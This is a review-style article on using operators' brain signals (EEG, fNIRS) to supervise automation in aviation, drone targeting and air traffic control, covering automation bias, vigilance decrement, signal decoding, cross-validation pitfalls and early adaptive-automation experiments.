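# Using an operator's brain signals to supervise AI in aviation, surgery and military control

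## What it means for brain signals to supervise an automated system

In brain-based supervision of automation, sensors record the brain activity of an operator overseeing a machine, and software uses the recording to change what the machine does. The main proposed uses are in aviation, surgery and military control, where a missed error can be fatal. The operator keeps working and gives no deliberate commands. Designers hope the recording will reveal that the operator is tired, overloaded or misled before a mistake takes effect.

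*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 people in virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a simulated drone passing over open country. An aiming mark appeared over each object on the ground, red if an AI assistant classed the object as a target and blue if it did not, and the operator pressed a button for "target" or "non-target". When the assistant wrongly marked a target blue, many operators pressed "non-target". In dim light, when the AI was wrong, the average operator chose correctly only 43.5% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. The experiment also recorded EEG (electroencephalography, the brain's electrical activity measured by electrodes on the scalp). In the trials where people went along with the wrong colour, the averaged signal towards the back of the head still differed between targets and non-targets.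 The visual system had apparently registered the object correctly even though the operator pressed the wrong button.

This does not prove that the operator knew, because an average over many trials cannot show what one person noticed in one trial. The researchers also analysed the recordings afterwards, so the recordings did not affect how any drone behaved. Still, if software could read that response in time, it could flag the button press as a possible error.

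### Why people fail as overseers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take four requirements for an overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the power to change what the machine does, enough knowledge to recognise a fault, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, point out that fatigue undermines this kind of self-control.

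Brain signals may show that an operator is exhausted, and they may let the operator act faster than by reaching for a switch. But they cannot supply knowledge the operator lacks, because an operator who does not suspect that the machine is wrong produces no response to the error for software to decode.

The drone operator's press is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms, errors of commission (acting on bad advice) and errors of omission (doing nothing because no alert came). The strength of the bias depends heavily on the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI made wrong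 suggestions. Accuracy also fell among more experienced radiologists, though by less.

Kahn and colleagues found a much milder effect. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft, gave them advice, and let them change their answers. They then compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who did the same task. When the AI was wrong and the correct answer was visible, the cadets followed the AI an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, doing so in about 45% of trials. A safeguard that only made these people warier of the AI would therefore have led them to reject correct advice even more often.

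The effort needed to correct a system also affects how well people supervise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. This supports using a brain signal, which requires no extra action from the operator, but it equally supports making manual corrections easier.

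Operators can also get bored. In Norman Mackworth's classic studies, people watched a simulated radar display for rare signals, and their detection dropped markedly within the first half hour (*Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*). Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The effect is robust, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that some studies do not find it, that both heavy and light demands can bring it on, and that it may be easier to see in a group than in one person. That would make it harder for a monitor to detect, because the monitor has to judge one person at a time.

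Automation also turns an active controller into the passive supervisor of a system that very rarely fails, and over time the supervisor gets worse at predicting what the system will do next, as *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains. An operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing and is slow to take over is "out of the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer." They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. They see the same pattern in people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own). Users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

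The drawbacks of automation appear when the operator has to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation took over more of the work, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Taking over also takes time. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), the driver of a partly automated car has to regain a picture of the road, interpret the car's request and get back on the controls. If brain signals trigger a handover to an operator who is still out of the loop, they may only delay the failure by a few seconds.

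On average, a person and a machine working together only partly cover for each other's faults. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. However, the combination scored 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, an estimate based on the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a shortfall of 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that, in the 2024 analysis, the combination scored 0.46 higher than the better of the two when the person was stronger alone, and 0.54 lower when the AI was.

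These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't support conclusions about autopilots or surgical robots in particular. But by the standard they set, an interface that raises a struggling operator's score is not worth using if the machine would have scored higher alone.

### Reading the operator without a command

Most early brain-computer interfaces let paralysed people communicate by issuing commands. In an active interface, the user deliberately produces brain activity, for instance by imagining a hand movement, and the computer turns it into an instruction. A reactive interface flashes options on a screen and detects which one the user is attending to. Both require concentration, and both pass their errors directly to the device, as *On the Applicability of Brain Reading for Predictive Human-Machine Interfaces in Robotics* points out. A pilot with a full workload has little concentration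 to spare for either.

A passive brain-computer interface reads a person's mental state from brain activity without the person trying to send a command. In *Towards Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2011), Zander and Kothe proposed applying the technology to human-machine systems generally. While the person flies the aircraft or watches the screen, the interface estimates their workload, their attention or whether they have perceived an error. "Passive" describes only the operator's part, and the machine can still take drastic action based on the estimate.

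Most of this work uses two kinds of sensor, EEG and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), because neither requires surgery. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity every few thousandths of a second, fast enough to catch its response to a single event. The signal is faint, though, and blinks or muscle tension in the face or neck can drown it out. fNIRS shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. These changes lag behind neural activity by several seconds, so fNIRS suits slow states such as sustained workload but is of little use for stopping an action already under way. Researchers have used such sensors to monitor drone pilots, according to *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*.

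*Passive brain-computer interfaces* (Ronca, Longo and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles that remain to using brain signals outside the laboratory. The signals differ between people and drift over time, calibration is slow, movement interferes with the recordings, and some experiments confuse a mental state with the task that produced it.

### One loop, four roles

Every design in this field runs the same loop. Sensors record brain activity, and software decodes the recording into an estimate, such as "workload high" or "error perceived". A rule determines whether the estimate justifies action. If so, the machine acts, and the system observes the result, including the operator's reaction to the change. *Closed-loop cognitive state control* (Mourad, 2026), a proposal with no original data, traces this pattern in both medical implants and adaptive automation.

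The rule for how a system responds to an operator's decoded mental state deserves as much attention as the decoding, which gets most of it. Once a system detects that a controller is overloaded, it must still decide whether to remove a task, delay one, call a colleague or leave the person alone. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that adapt to the overseer's cognitive state as promising and treats the choice of remedy as an open question.

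The oldest use of the signal is to shift tasks between person and machine. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three ways to set the level of automation in a cockpit. Static automation stays at a fixed level until the pilot switches it on or off. Adaptable automation lets the pilot choose the level by hand, which adds a task for someone who may already be overloaded. Adaptive automation changes the level by itself, taking over work when the pilot is overloaded and handing some back when the pilot has too little to do. Brain activity is one possible trigger, alongside heart rate, eye movements, the phase of flight and the pilot's performance. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes the first brain-based version, by Pope and colleagues, which moved a tracking task between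 person and computer according to an index of engagement.

A signal can also stop or reverse an action. When people notice a mistake, including one made by a machine, EEG shows a brief response known as an error-related potential. A system that detects this response can halt a robot arm, undo a selection or hand over control. *Affective Aspects of Perceived Loss of Control* cites an experiment by Zander and colleagues that used such responses to improve the path of a cursor towards its target. The system must detect the response quickly and raise few false alarms, because each false alarm interrupts a correct action.

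In group decisions, the signal can serve as evidence of how reliable each person's answer is. *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments* describes a system in which the operators made every decision. Software estimated from EEG, reaction times and other measurements how likely each person was to be right, and gave more weight in the group's verdict to the answers it estimated were more likely to be right. The part of such an estimate that comes from brain activity is called neural confidence. A wrong estimate does less damage in a group decision than in an override, because other people's answers can outweigh it. Baker and colleagues propose a similar use for the drone operator, who would be prompted to think again when the button press and the brain response disagree.

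The remaining role of brain signals is to train the machine. Each error response counts against the action that provoked it, and over many repetitions the machine learns to avoid such actions. A single misread response matters little if errors are random, because random errors, unlike systematic ones, tend to average out. A systematic error could arise when an operator stops watching and so produces no error responses, which a learning system could treat as approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related loop in AI agents, where training on feedback from weakened overseers reinforces the weakness.

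### How far the evidence reaches

Claims about these systems rest on very different kinds of test. They form a ladder:

1. Offline decoding. Researchers record people at work and check afterwards whether software can tell, for example, high workload from low.
2. Simulated teams. Software combines recordings from separate people into groups that never met, and scores the decisions those groups would have made.
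3. Closed-loop laboratory test. The decoded signal changes the machine's behaviour while a volunteer is working.
4. Simulator test with professionals. Pilots, controllers or surgeons use the closed loop on a realistic version of their own job.
5. Operational use. The system acts on the signal during real flights, operations or missions.

A realistic setting alone does not move a study up a rung. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions* concerns pilots in real aircraft, but monitoring workload remains on the first rung as long as nothing in the cockpit responds to the measurements. The drone experiment is on the second rung, and Baker and colleagues name a live, closed-loop test as the next step.

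The hard step is from the second rung to the third. Offline decoding supports a prediction that a certain pattern of brain activity tends to go with overload or a wrong answer. The claim that the system helps is causal, and Mourad rightly asks for separate evidence for it. Once the machine responds, the operator responds in turn, perhaps by relaxing or by fighting the system, and we cannot tell which from a recording made without that exchange.

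Even a closed-loop test can mislead if the comparison is weak. If a controller does better when an EEG monitor triggers extra automation than with no help at all, the extra automation may explain the whole improvement. Medicine has handled this better. Mourad cites a 2024 crossover trial in Parkinson's disease as the clearest proof that closing the loop has a benefit beyond that of the brain stimulation it controls. An equivalent control-room test would compare the EEG-triggered system with the best safeguard that needs no brain data, using the same team, task and faulty machine.

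There are many possible alternatives to brain signals. A pilot can set the level of automation by hand or say "I'm overloaded". Training may explain why the cadets handled wrong advice better, though Kahn and colleagues could not prove it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but this correlation still needs a controlled test. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies. It found that when people received AI explanations and also learned how their decisions had turned out, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone. When people received explanations without learning the outcomes, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two alone.

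For the drone operator, the obvious alternative to using brain signals is to delay the coloured mark until the operator has had a look. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared a fast, less accurate assistant with a slower, more accurate one. When the assistant was wrong, individual operators were right 50.2% of the time with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one, before any brain data were used in the decision. The assistants differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the delay. Even so, an EEG cap has to work better than simple changes of this kind.

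## How a brain recording becomes an estimate of workload, attention or perceived error

An EEG cap records one fluctuating voltage per electrode, usually tens of millionths of a volt. To act on a pilot's state, software has to recognise that state from a few seconds of this signal, so it cannot average over many trials as Baker and colleagues did with the drone operators.

### From electrode to decision

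To decode the signal, software first cleans it and computes a few informative quantities, called features, over short stretches of the recording (White and Power, 2023, *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*). A classifier, a program trained on earlier recordings, then uses the features to pick the most likely mental state.

*Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for recording and cleaning brain signals. The researchers recorded airline pilots in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center, using 26 electrodes and 500 readings a second. One filter kept only oscillations between 0.5 and 40 hertz (cycles per second), which removes slow drift and much of the electrical noise from muscles. Another removed the 50-hertz hum of the mains. Blinks overlap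 with brain activity in frequency, so the researchers used independent component analysis, which splits a recording into signals that vary independently of one another. They deleted the components that matched eye movements and rebuilt the recording from the rest. Finally, they discarded stretches with implausible jumps, which often come from movement.

The researchers then cut the recording into two-second windows, each overlapping the last by half a second, and calculated the signal's power at each frequency in each window. Using longer windows makes the estimate steadier but delays any warning based on it.

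The simplest classifiers multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Linear discriminant analysis, a common choice, finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples, such as recordings from an easy and a hard task. If the total passes a threshold, the output is "high workload". Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) argue in *Windows into the mind* that a detector with many misses would hardly justify the trouble of collecting the data. One with many false alarms could disrupt the flight and the traffic around it, and pilots would soon stop trusting it.

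fNIRS recordings need their own treatment. Software converts the light that reaches each detector into concentrations of oxygenated and deoxygenated blood. The light also passes through the scalp, where blood flow follows heartbeat and breathing. Hamann and colleagues therefore placed extra detectors close to the light sources, where they pick up mainly the scalp, and removed that contribution statistically.

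### Signatures of workload, recognition and error

The textbook sign of rising workload is more power in the theta band (4–8 hertz) over the front of the head and less in the alpha band (roughly 8–12 hertz) over the parietal area, towards the back. Hamann and Carstengerdes link this pattern to a network of frontal and parietal regions that controls attention and working memory.

Mental states other than workload also change frontal theta and parietal alpha. Mental fatigue raises frontal theta, as workload does, but it also raises parietal alpha, which workload lowers. In a pilot who is both overloaded and tired, the two effects on alpha may cancel out, and a system that relies on alpha would then not offer the pilot help. Frequent task switching, which is normal in a cockpit, also affects alpha, and negative emotions affect frontal theta. *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload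 and Stress Level* (Bagheri and Power, 2022) notes that workload and stress often change together in real life, so a decoder designed around only one of them may be unreliable.

Theta and alpha power are suited to measuring states that last for minutes. To estimate whether a pilot has noticed a particular alarm, software examines the brain's response in the second or so after it sounds. This response is a series of peaks and troughs, named for their polarity and approximate timing. The N200 is a negative deflection about 200 milliseconds after an event and is often larger when the event is unexpected. The P300 is a positive deflection that begins around 300 milliseconds after the event, is strongest over the parietal area and grows when a rare event matters to the person's task. A clear P300 after an alarm suggests that the pilot treated it as relevant, but not that the pilot understood it.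 To find these responses, the software must know precisely when the event happened, which is easy for an alarm the aircraft sounds but much harder for a fuel leak that develops over several minutes.

Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022), in *Error-related potentials*, list four situations in which people produce error-related potentials (ErrPs): when they notice their own slip, when feedback shows that a choice was wrong, when they watch a person or machine make a mistake, and when a brain-computer interface does something they did not intend. An ErrP is typically a negative deflection over the front and centre of the scalp, followed by a positive one further back. According to Fava, Villani and Sabattini (2025), in *Error-related potentials in EEG signals*, the negative deflection comes about 50–100 milliseconds after the unexpected event and the positive one about 200–300 milliseconds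 after it.

Someone who supervises a machine mostly observes errors, and the brain's response to an observed error is smaller and later than the response to one's own. *Beyond passive observation* (2023) gives a range of 50–350 milliseconds for the negative part and about 600 for the positive part. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2022) describes an experiment by van Schie and colleagues in which the negative peak came at 252 milliseconds. A decoder that needs the whole waveform therefore cannot stop a robot arm until more than half a second after the mistake. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán concluded in *Errare machinale est* (2014), based on over a decade of research, that the response can be detected from a single event.

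### Combining electrodes

Each electrode picks up a mixture of activity from much of the brain, so two mental states may differ in how the signals at different electrodes vary together, even if the power at each electrode stays the same. The invented numbers below give an example for one frontal and one parietal electrode. Variance measures a signal's power, and covariance measures how much two signals rise and fall together.

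| | Low workload | High workload | New window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at each electrode | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Covariance between them | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of the sum | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| Variance of the difference | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Power at either electrode can't distinguish low from high workload here, because it is 5 in both states. Subtracting one signal from the other gives a variance of 5 + 5 − 2×4 = 2 under low workload and 5 + 5 − 2×1 = 8 under high workload, where 4 and 1 are the covariances between the signals. A weighted combination like this is called a spatial filter. The method of common spatial patterns searches for the weights that make the ratio of variances between the two states as extreme as possible. In this example the method would yield the subtraction, because it changes the variance by a factor of 4, compared with 1.5 for the sum.

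Covariance methods use the whole set of variances and covariances, the covariance matrix, and ask which state's average matrix lies closest to that of the new window. In the Riemannian version, distance depends on ratios. Compared with low workload, the new window's sum has 14/18 of the variance and its difference 6/2. Software takes the natural logarithm of each ratio, squares both, adds them and takes the square root:

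$$\sqrt{(\ln \tfrac{14}{18})^2 + (\ln \tfrac{6}{2})^2} \approx 1.13$$

The same calculation for high workload, with ratios of 14/12 and 6/8, gives about 0.33, so the software classifies the window as high workload. When the numbers are less simple, the software must first find the two combinations of signals that replace the sum and the difference. The distances stay the same if an electrode's amplification changes equally in all the recordings. The basic method also has few settings to tune, which reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data.

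### Calibration, drift and new users

Brain responses differ so much between people that most systems need calibration, a session in which the user supplies labelled examples. The calibration becomes less accurate over time, and *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) lists some reasons. Sensors shift slightly, nervous volunteers relax or grow drowsy, and people with tired eyes squint, which adds high-frequency muscle activity to the recording.

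Replacing the electrodes may account for little of the variation between sessions. Estepp and Christensen (2015) replaced them between two sessions and found that workload decoding was no less accurate (*Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*). But variation between sessions was still enough of a problem that Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) organised a competition on it, described in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*.

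Workload classifiers trained on one task also do not generalise well to others. Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023) note this problem in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* and propose a new way of extracting frontal theta to address it. A pilot's work changes between cruise and approach, so a detector calibrated on one laboratory task may not measure the pilot's workload reliably.

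Fava and colleagues tried to do without personal calibration. They trained ErrP detectors on people from one experiment and tested them on different people from another, a demanding and realistic test. One detector reached 80.4% accuracy and appears to have caught practically every error, with a recall (hit rate) of 99.9%. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of positive calls that are right), was 89.1%.

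But a program that always answered "no error" would have scored about the same as the detector. A recall of 99.9% and an F1 score of 89.1% imply a precision of 80.4%. Because the detector missed almost no positives, nearly all its wrong answers, 19.6% of trials, must have been false positives. These figures are consistent only if about 80% of all trials belonged to the "positive" class and the detector put virtually every trial in it. Fava and colleagues state that correct actions far outnumbered errors, so the positive class was almost certainly "no error".

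### How random cross-validation overstates accuracy

Researchers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by cross-validation. They train the classifier on all but one part of the data, test it on that part, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Workload experiments typically keep a volunteer at one level of difficulty for minutes, and the researchers then cut that block of recording into many short windows. If they shuffle the windows before dividing them into parts, nearly every test window has neighbours from the same block in the training data. The classifier can then score well by recognising signs of drowsiness or a slipped electrode that identify the block, even if it has learned nothing about workload.

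White and Power showed that, with shuffled windows, a classifier can score well without detecting emotion. They used public brain recordings of people watching film clips chosen to evoke emotions, and switched the labels of a randomly chosen half of the clips so that the labels no longer had any connection with emotion. The classifier still separated "negative" from "neutral" clips with 92.1% accuracy, compared with 90.9% for the true labels.

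Schroeder and colleagues tested how the way data are split affects workload classification, using recordings from 74 people in three experiments with a memory task. A classifier built on common spatial patterns scored 65.9% when they trained it on the first block and tested it on later ones, and 85.2% when they shuffled windows from the same recordings. The simplest Riemannian classifier rose only from 59.4% to 66% with shuffling. Shuffling therefore favoured the more flexible common spatial patterns classifier, which in the stricter test did about as well as a Riemannian classifier that used separate frequency bands (65.7%). Few papers let readers check for this effect. In a review that Schroeder and colleagues cite, only 25% of studies gave specific details of how they had split their data.

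Keeping blocks whole can make accuracy look too low. White and Power also ran an experiment with 12 people, using very short trials in random order to get a trustworthy reference value. For states that were hard to tell apart, recorded in one-minute trials, shuffling mostly overstated accuracy by about 8 to 12 percentage points, while testing on whole trials often understated it by about 6 to 11. They still regard the whole-trial figure as closer to what a working system would achieve, because such a system always classifies data recorded after its training.

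The size of the problem depends on the data, and researchers disagree about it. *Training on the test set?* (2018) re-analysed a well-known result by Spampinato and colleagues, who used EEG to identify the kind of image a person was viewing. Accuracy fell to chance when the test images came from blocks absent from the training data. The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) that similarity between signals recorded close together in time had contributed very little to their result, and that the critics' recordings were badly contaminated. For fNIRS the effect may be small. In *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark covering 23 tasks, average accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.6% when contiguous blocks replaced shuffled trials.

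### Tracing whether a pilot took in an alert

In *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* (2020), Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues made an early attempt to use event-related responses in a cockpit. They recruited 24 aircrew, mostly military pilots, and calibrated a classifier for each at a desk while the volunteer counted rare target tones among frequent standard ones. The classifier used the average voltages in eight consecutive 50-millisecond slices, starting 150 milliseconds after each tone, and its output ranged from 1 (like a standard tone) to 2 (like a target).

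The classifier labeled about 86% of tones correctly on average. But given the proportions in the paper, labeling every tone "standard" would have been correct for 82–89% of these two kinds of tone. The researchers excluded three people from the rest of the analysis because their classifiers did not perform significantly above chance, partly for technical reasons.

The volunteers then flew a simulated business jet through air traffic control messages and a series of faults, ending with an engine fire. A program called a cognitive model simulated how a pilot perceives an alert, recalls the procedure and acts. It predicted that each pilot would respond correctly to every message or alert within 25 seconds, which was right for 72% of the events. A version that also used EEG reached 87%. When a pilot had failed to respond properly, this version checked the brain response to the alert. If the output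 was below 1.5, it labelled the alert as one the pilot had treated as irrelevant, and the failure counted as correctly explained.

The gain is weaker evidence than it appears. The model used the EEG only after a failure, so the EEG could raise its score but never lower it. The original model left 58 of 210 events unexplained, and the EEG accounted for about 30 of them. A coin toss would have accounted for about 29 and brought the score to 86%. To show that the EEG revealed missed alerts, the researchers also needed to report how often it wrongly flagged alerts that the pilots had handled correctly. They did show how a classifier calibrated at a desk can feed a model of a pilot, but they ran the analysis after the flights, so it helped no pilot.

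### Workload in the A320 simulator

Researchers can't observe workload directly, so they make a task harder, label the recordings by difficulty, and check the labels against people's own ratings and their performance. Hamann and Carstengerdes complain that some machine-learning papers skip these checks, which makes it hard to tell what those papers' classifiers detected.

Hamann and colleagues tested 14 airline pilots, who averaged 4,039 flight hours, in a realistic A320 simulator for about an hour. The pilots held an altitude of 20,000 feet and dialled in headings from spoken commands. The task had four levels of difficulty, ranging from setting the heading they had just heard to setting the one from three commands earlier. After each five-minute block, the pilots rated their workload aloud. Their ratings rose with each level, from very low to high, but their accuracy in the heading task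 fell clearly only at the hardest level.

Four difficulty levels make six possible pairs. The measures differed widely in how many of these pairs they could separate:

| Measure | Pairs separated, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Pilot's spoken rating | 6 |
| fNIRS, deoxygenated blood, left frontal | 5 |
| Heart rate | 4 |
| EEG, frontal theta at the midline | 3 |
| Accuracy in the heading task | 3 |
| EEG, parietal alpha | 0 |
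| Eye movements | 0 |

The spoken rating did best, but it had an advantage because the pilots knew how hard each block had been. Heart rate, which needs no sensors on the head, separated more pairs than any EEG measure. With so few pilots, the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The results also compare group averages over five-minute blocks, so they don't show how often a measure would be right about one pilot at one moment.

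The German researchers had earlier tested whether their measures responded to workload and nothing else. Hamann and Carstengerdes describe two simulator experiments with the same equipment. One varied the difficulty for 35 people over about 45 minutes, and the other tired people out with 90 minutes at a constant, moderate difficulty. EEG and fNIRS together could distinguish all four levels of workload. But frontal theta also rose with fatigue, and the fNIRS results on fatigue were inconclusive. The researchers conclude that frontal activity indicates rising demand but not its cause.

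How much it matters whether a signal reflects workload or fatigue depends on what the system does with the estimate. If the system only turns on a warning light, the pilot could work out the cause. A system that takes over tasks must distinguish overload from exhaustion, because confusing them could lead it to adapt in the wrong direction. Hamann and Carstengerdes suggest using context to tell them apart. Frontal activity that rises along with heart rate just after a system failure probably indicates workload, whereas the same activity after hours of uneventful cruising probably indicates fatigue. They report that no aircraft yet has an assistance system that adapts to the pilot's state.

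### Detecting a pilot who is out of the loop

The highest accuracies come from a Hong Kong Polytechnic University study, *Keeping pilots in the loop* (Yiu, Ng and colleagues, 2025). In an A320 simulator, 24 cadet pilots flew from Hong Kong towards Fukuoka, cruising for about an hour with both autopilot and automatic thrust, with the autopilot alone, or by hand. Software turned each two-second window of EEG into five coloured maps of power across the scalp, one for each frequency band. A neural network classified runs of five successive windows and identified the flight condition with 99.2% accuracy. Within the fully automated flights, another network distinguished "out of the loop" from "in the loop" with 99.1% accuracy.

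These numbers do not predict performance on a new flight. The researchers shuffled the windows from each pilot's recording in each condition and set aside 10% for testing, so the training data contained windows from the same pilot and the same hour as those used for testing. Each pilot also flew each condition only once, so any incidental difference between the recordings, such as the fit of the headset, would have helped the network tell the conditions apart. The earlier mind-wandering detectors that Yiu and colleagues cite for comparison mostly reached 65–70%. Because White and Power obtained 92.1% from meaningless labels, a test on pilots absent from the training data would be far more informative.

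The "out of the loop" label is also questionable. From time to time a tablet turned red and sounded a signal, and the pilot had to touch it. The researchers used a statistical procedure to divide the reaction times into a faster and a slower group, and labelled the slower group "out of the loop". But how quickly a pilot touches a tablet may not show whether they are keeping track of what the autopilot is doing.

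Yiu and colleagues propose using the detector to reduce automation when the pilot is out of the loop and to increase it when manual flying becomes too demanding. They treat flight with the autopilot alone as the best state because pilots reacted fastest in it, averaging 858 milliseconds, compared with 1,008 with full automation and 991 when flying by hand. Those averages come from cruises flown entirely in one condition, whereas the proposed system would withdraw automatic thrust mid-flight from a pilot who had stopped paying attention. The pilot would then have to notice the change and take control of the aircraft's speed, and the experiment did not measure how well pilots do this.

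## Moving tasks between operator and automation as workload changes

Yiu and colleagues proposed taking automatic thrust away from pilots who had lost track of their aircraft, but they ran their detector only on recordings. Other researchers have let a detector act while a pilot or air traffic controller was working, to test whether operators do better when the machine responds to them.

### How the loop decides

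An adaptive system computes an index of the operator's workload or engagement every few seconds and compares it with two thresholds. The machine takes over a task when the index rises above the upper threshold and returns a task to the operator when it falls below the lower one. Task assignments stay the same while the index is between the two. The designer must also choose which task to transfer. Laboratory systems usually transfer one self-contained task, such as keeping a drifting cursor on a target.

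The best-known index measures engagement:

$$E = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

Here β, α and θ are the EEG's power in the beta (12–30 hertz), alpha and theta bands. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) explain in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* that beta power rises with arousal and attention, while alpha and theta power rise as attention fades. The index comes from the engagement system that Alan Pope and colleagues built at NASA in 1995. Their software recalculated it every two seconds from the last 40 seconds of EEG.

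This example of a switching decision uses invented numbers. An attentive pilot has a beta power of 6 and alpha and theta powers of 10 each, so the index is 6/(10 + 10) = 0.30. The designer sets the thresholds at 0.24 and 0.36, and requires the index to stay past a threshold for 10 seconds before any task moves. While the computer is doing the tracking task, the pilot's mind wanders. Beta drops to 4.4 and alpha rises to 12, so the index falls to 4.4/(12 + 10) = 0.20.

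The system responds late because it averages the index over 40 seconds. The average *t* seconds into the lapse is 0.30 − 0.10 × *t*/40, so it takes 24 seconds to reach the threshold of 0.24. It then has to stay below the threshold for 10 more seconds, so the pilot gets the tracking task back 34 seconds after the lapse began. That delay may be acceptable on a long cruise, but it is far too long in an emergency.

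Tracking by hand makes the pilot more alert, and the index rises to 0.31. Since 0.31 lies between the two thresholds, the pilot keeps the task. With a single threshold at 0.30 and no delay, the computer would have taken the task back, the pilot would have become less alert again, and the switching could have continued indefinitely. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis.

The engagement index is less suited to detecting overload, because higher workload raises theta and lowers alpha, and the two changes can cancel out. If the pilot's alpha fell from 10 to 7 while theta rose from 10 to 13, their sum would still be 20 and the index would still be 0.30. How much this matters depends on which electrodes the system uses, but it is one reason later designers replaced the fixed formula with a classifier calibrated on each operator.

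### Early tests of whether timing matters

Pope's team used the loop to choose between candidate indices. Under negative feedback, the system gave the tracking task to the person when engagement was low and to the computer when engagement was high, so that the index moved back towards the middle. Positive feedback reversed the rule. An index that followed engagement should keep the loop stable under negative feedback and make it unstable under positive feedback.

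That test could identify a responsive index, but it couldn't show that the person benefited from the brain signal. Switching a tracking task between manual and automatic control might improve performance simply by breaking the monotony. Prinzel (1998) tried to separate the two explanations in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, a dissertation whose committee included Pope. He randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. In the first, each person's own EEG controlled the switching. Each member of the second group was "yoked" to someone in the first and received the same sequence of switches. The third group received a random sequence with similar properties.

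The people whose own EEG drove the switching made smaller tracking errors than the other two groups. They also rated their workload lower on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a standard post-task questionnaire. Their brain responses to tones in a second task were larger, which suggests they had more attention to spare.

This comparison is well designed because the yoked group had the same amount of automation and the same number of switches as the EEG group. But the yoked group's switches were timed for other participants. The study had no group without switching, so part of the EEG group's advantage could come from badly timed switches disrupting the yoked group.

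In a 2007 experiment, Wilson and Russell tested whether the timing of aid to an operator matters. Volunteers operated simulated uninhabited aircraft while a neural network classified their workload as high or low from EEG and other physiological signals. Aid given when the network detected high workload improved performance compared with no aid, and improved it significantly more than aid given at random times. The benefit was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered the aid separately for each operator than when they used a group average. Timing can therefore matter, at least in a laboratory task, but the result cannot be credited to the brain recordings alone because the network also used other signals.

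### Clearing the radar screen for an overloaded controller

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested adaptive automation in a realistic air traffic control simulator. The participants were 12 students finishing three years of training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic, and a classifier learned which features of frontal theta and parietal alpha separated the two.

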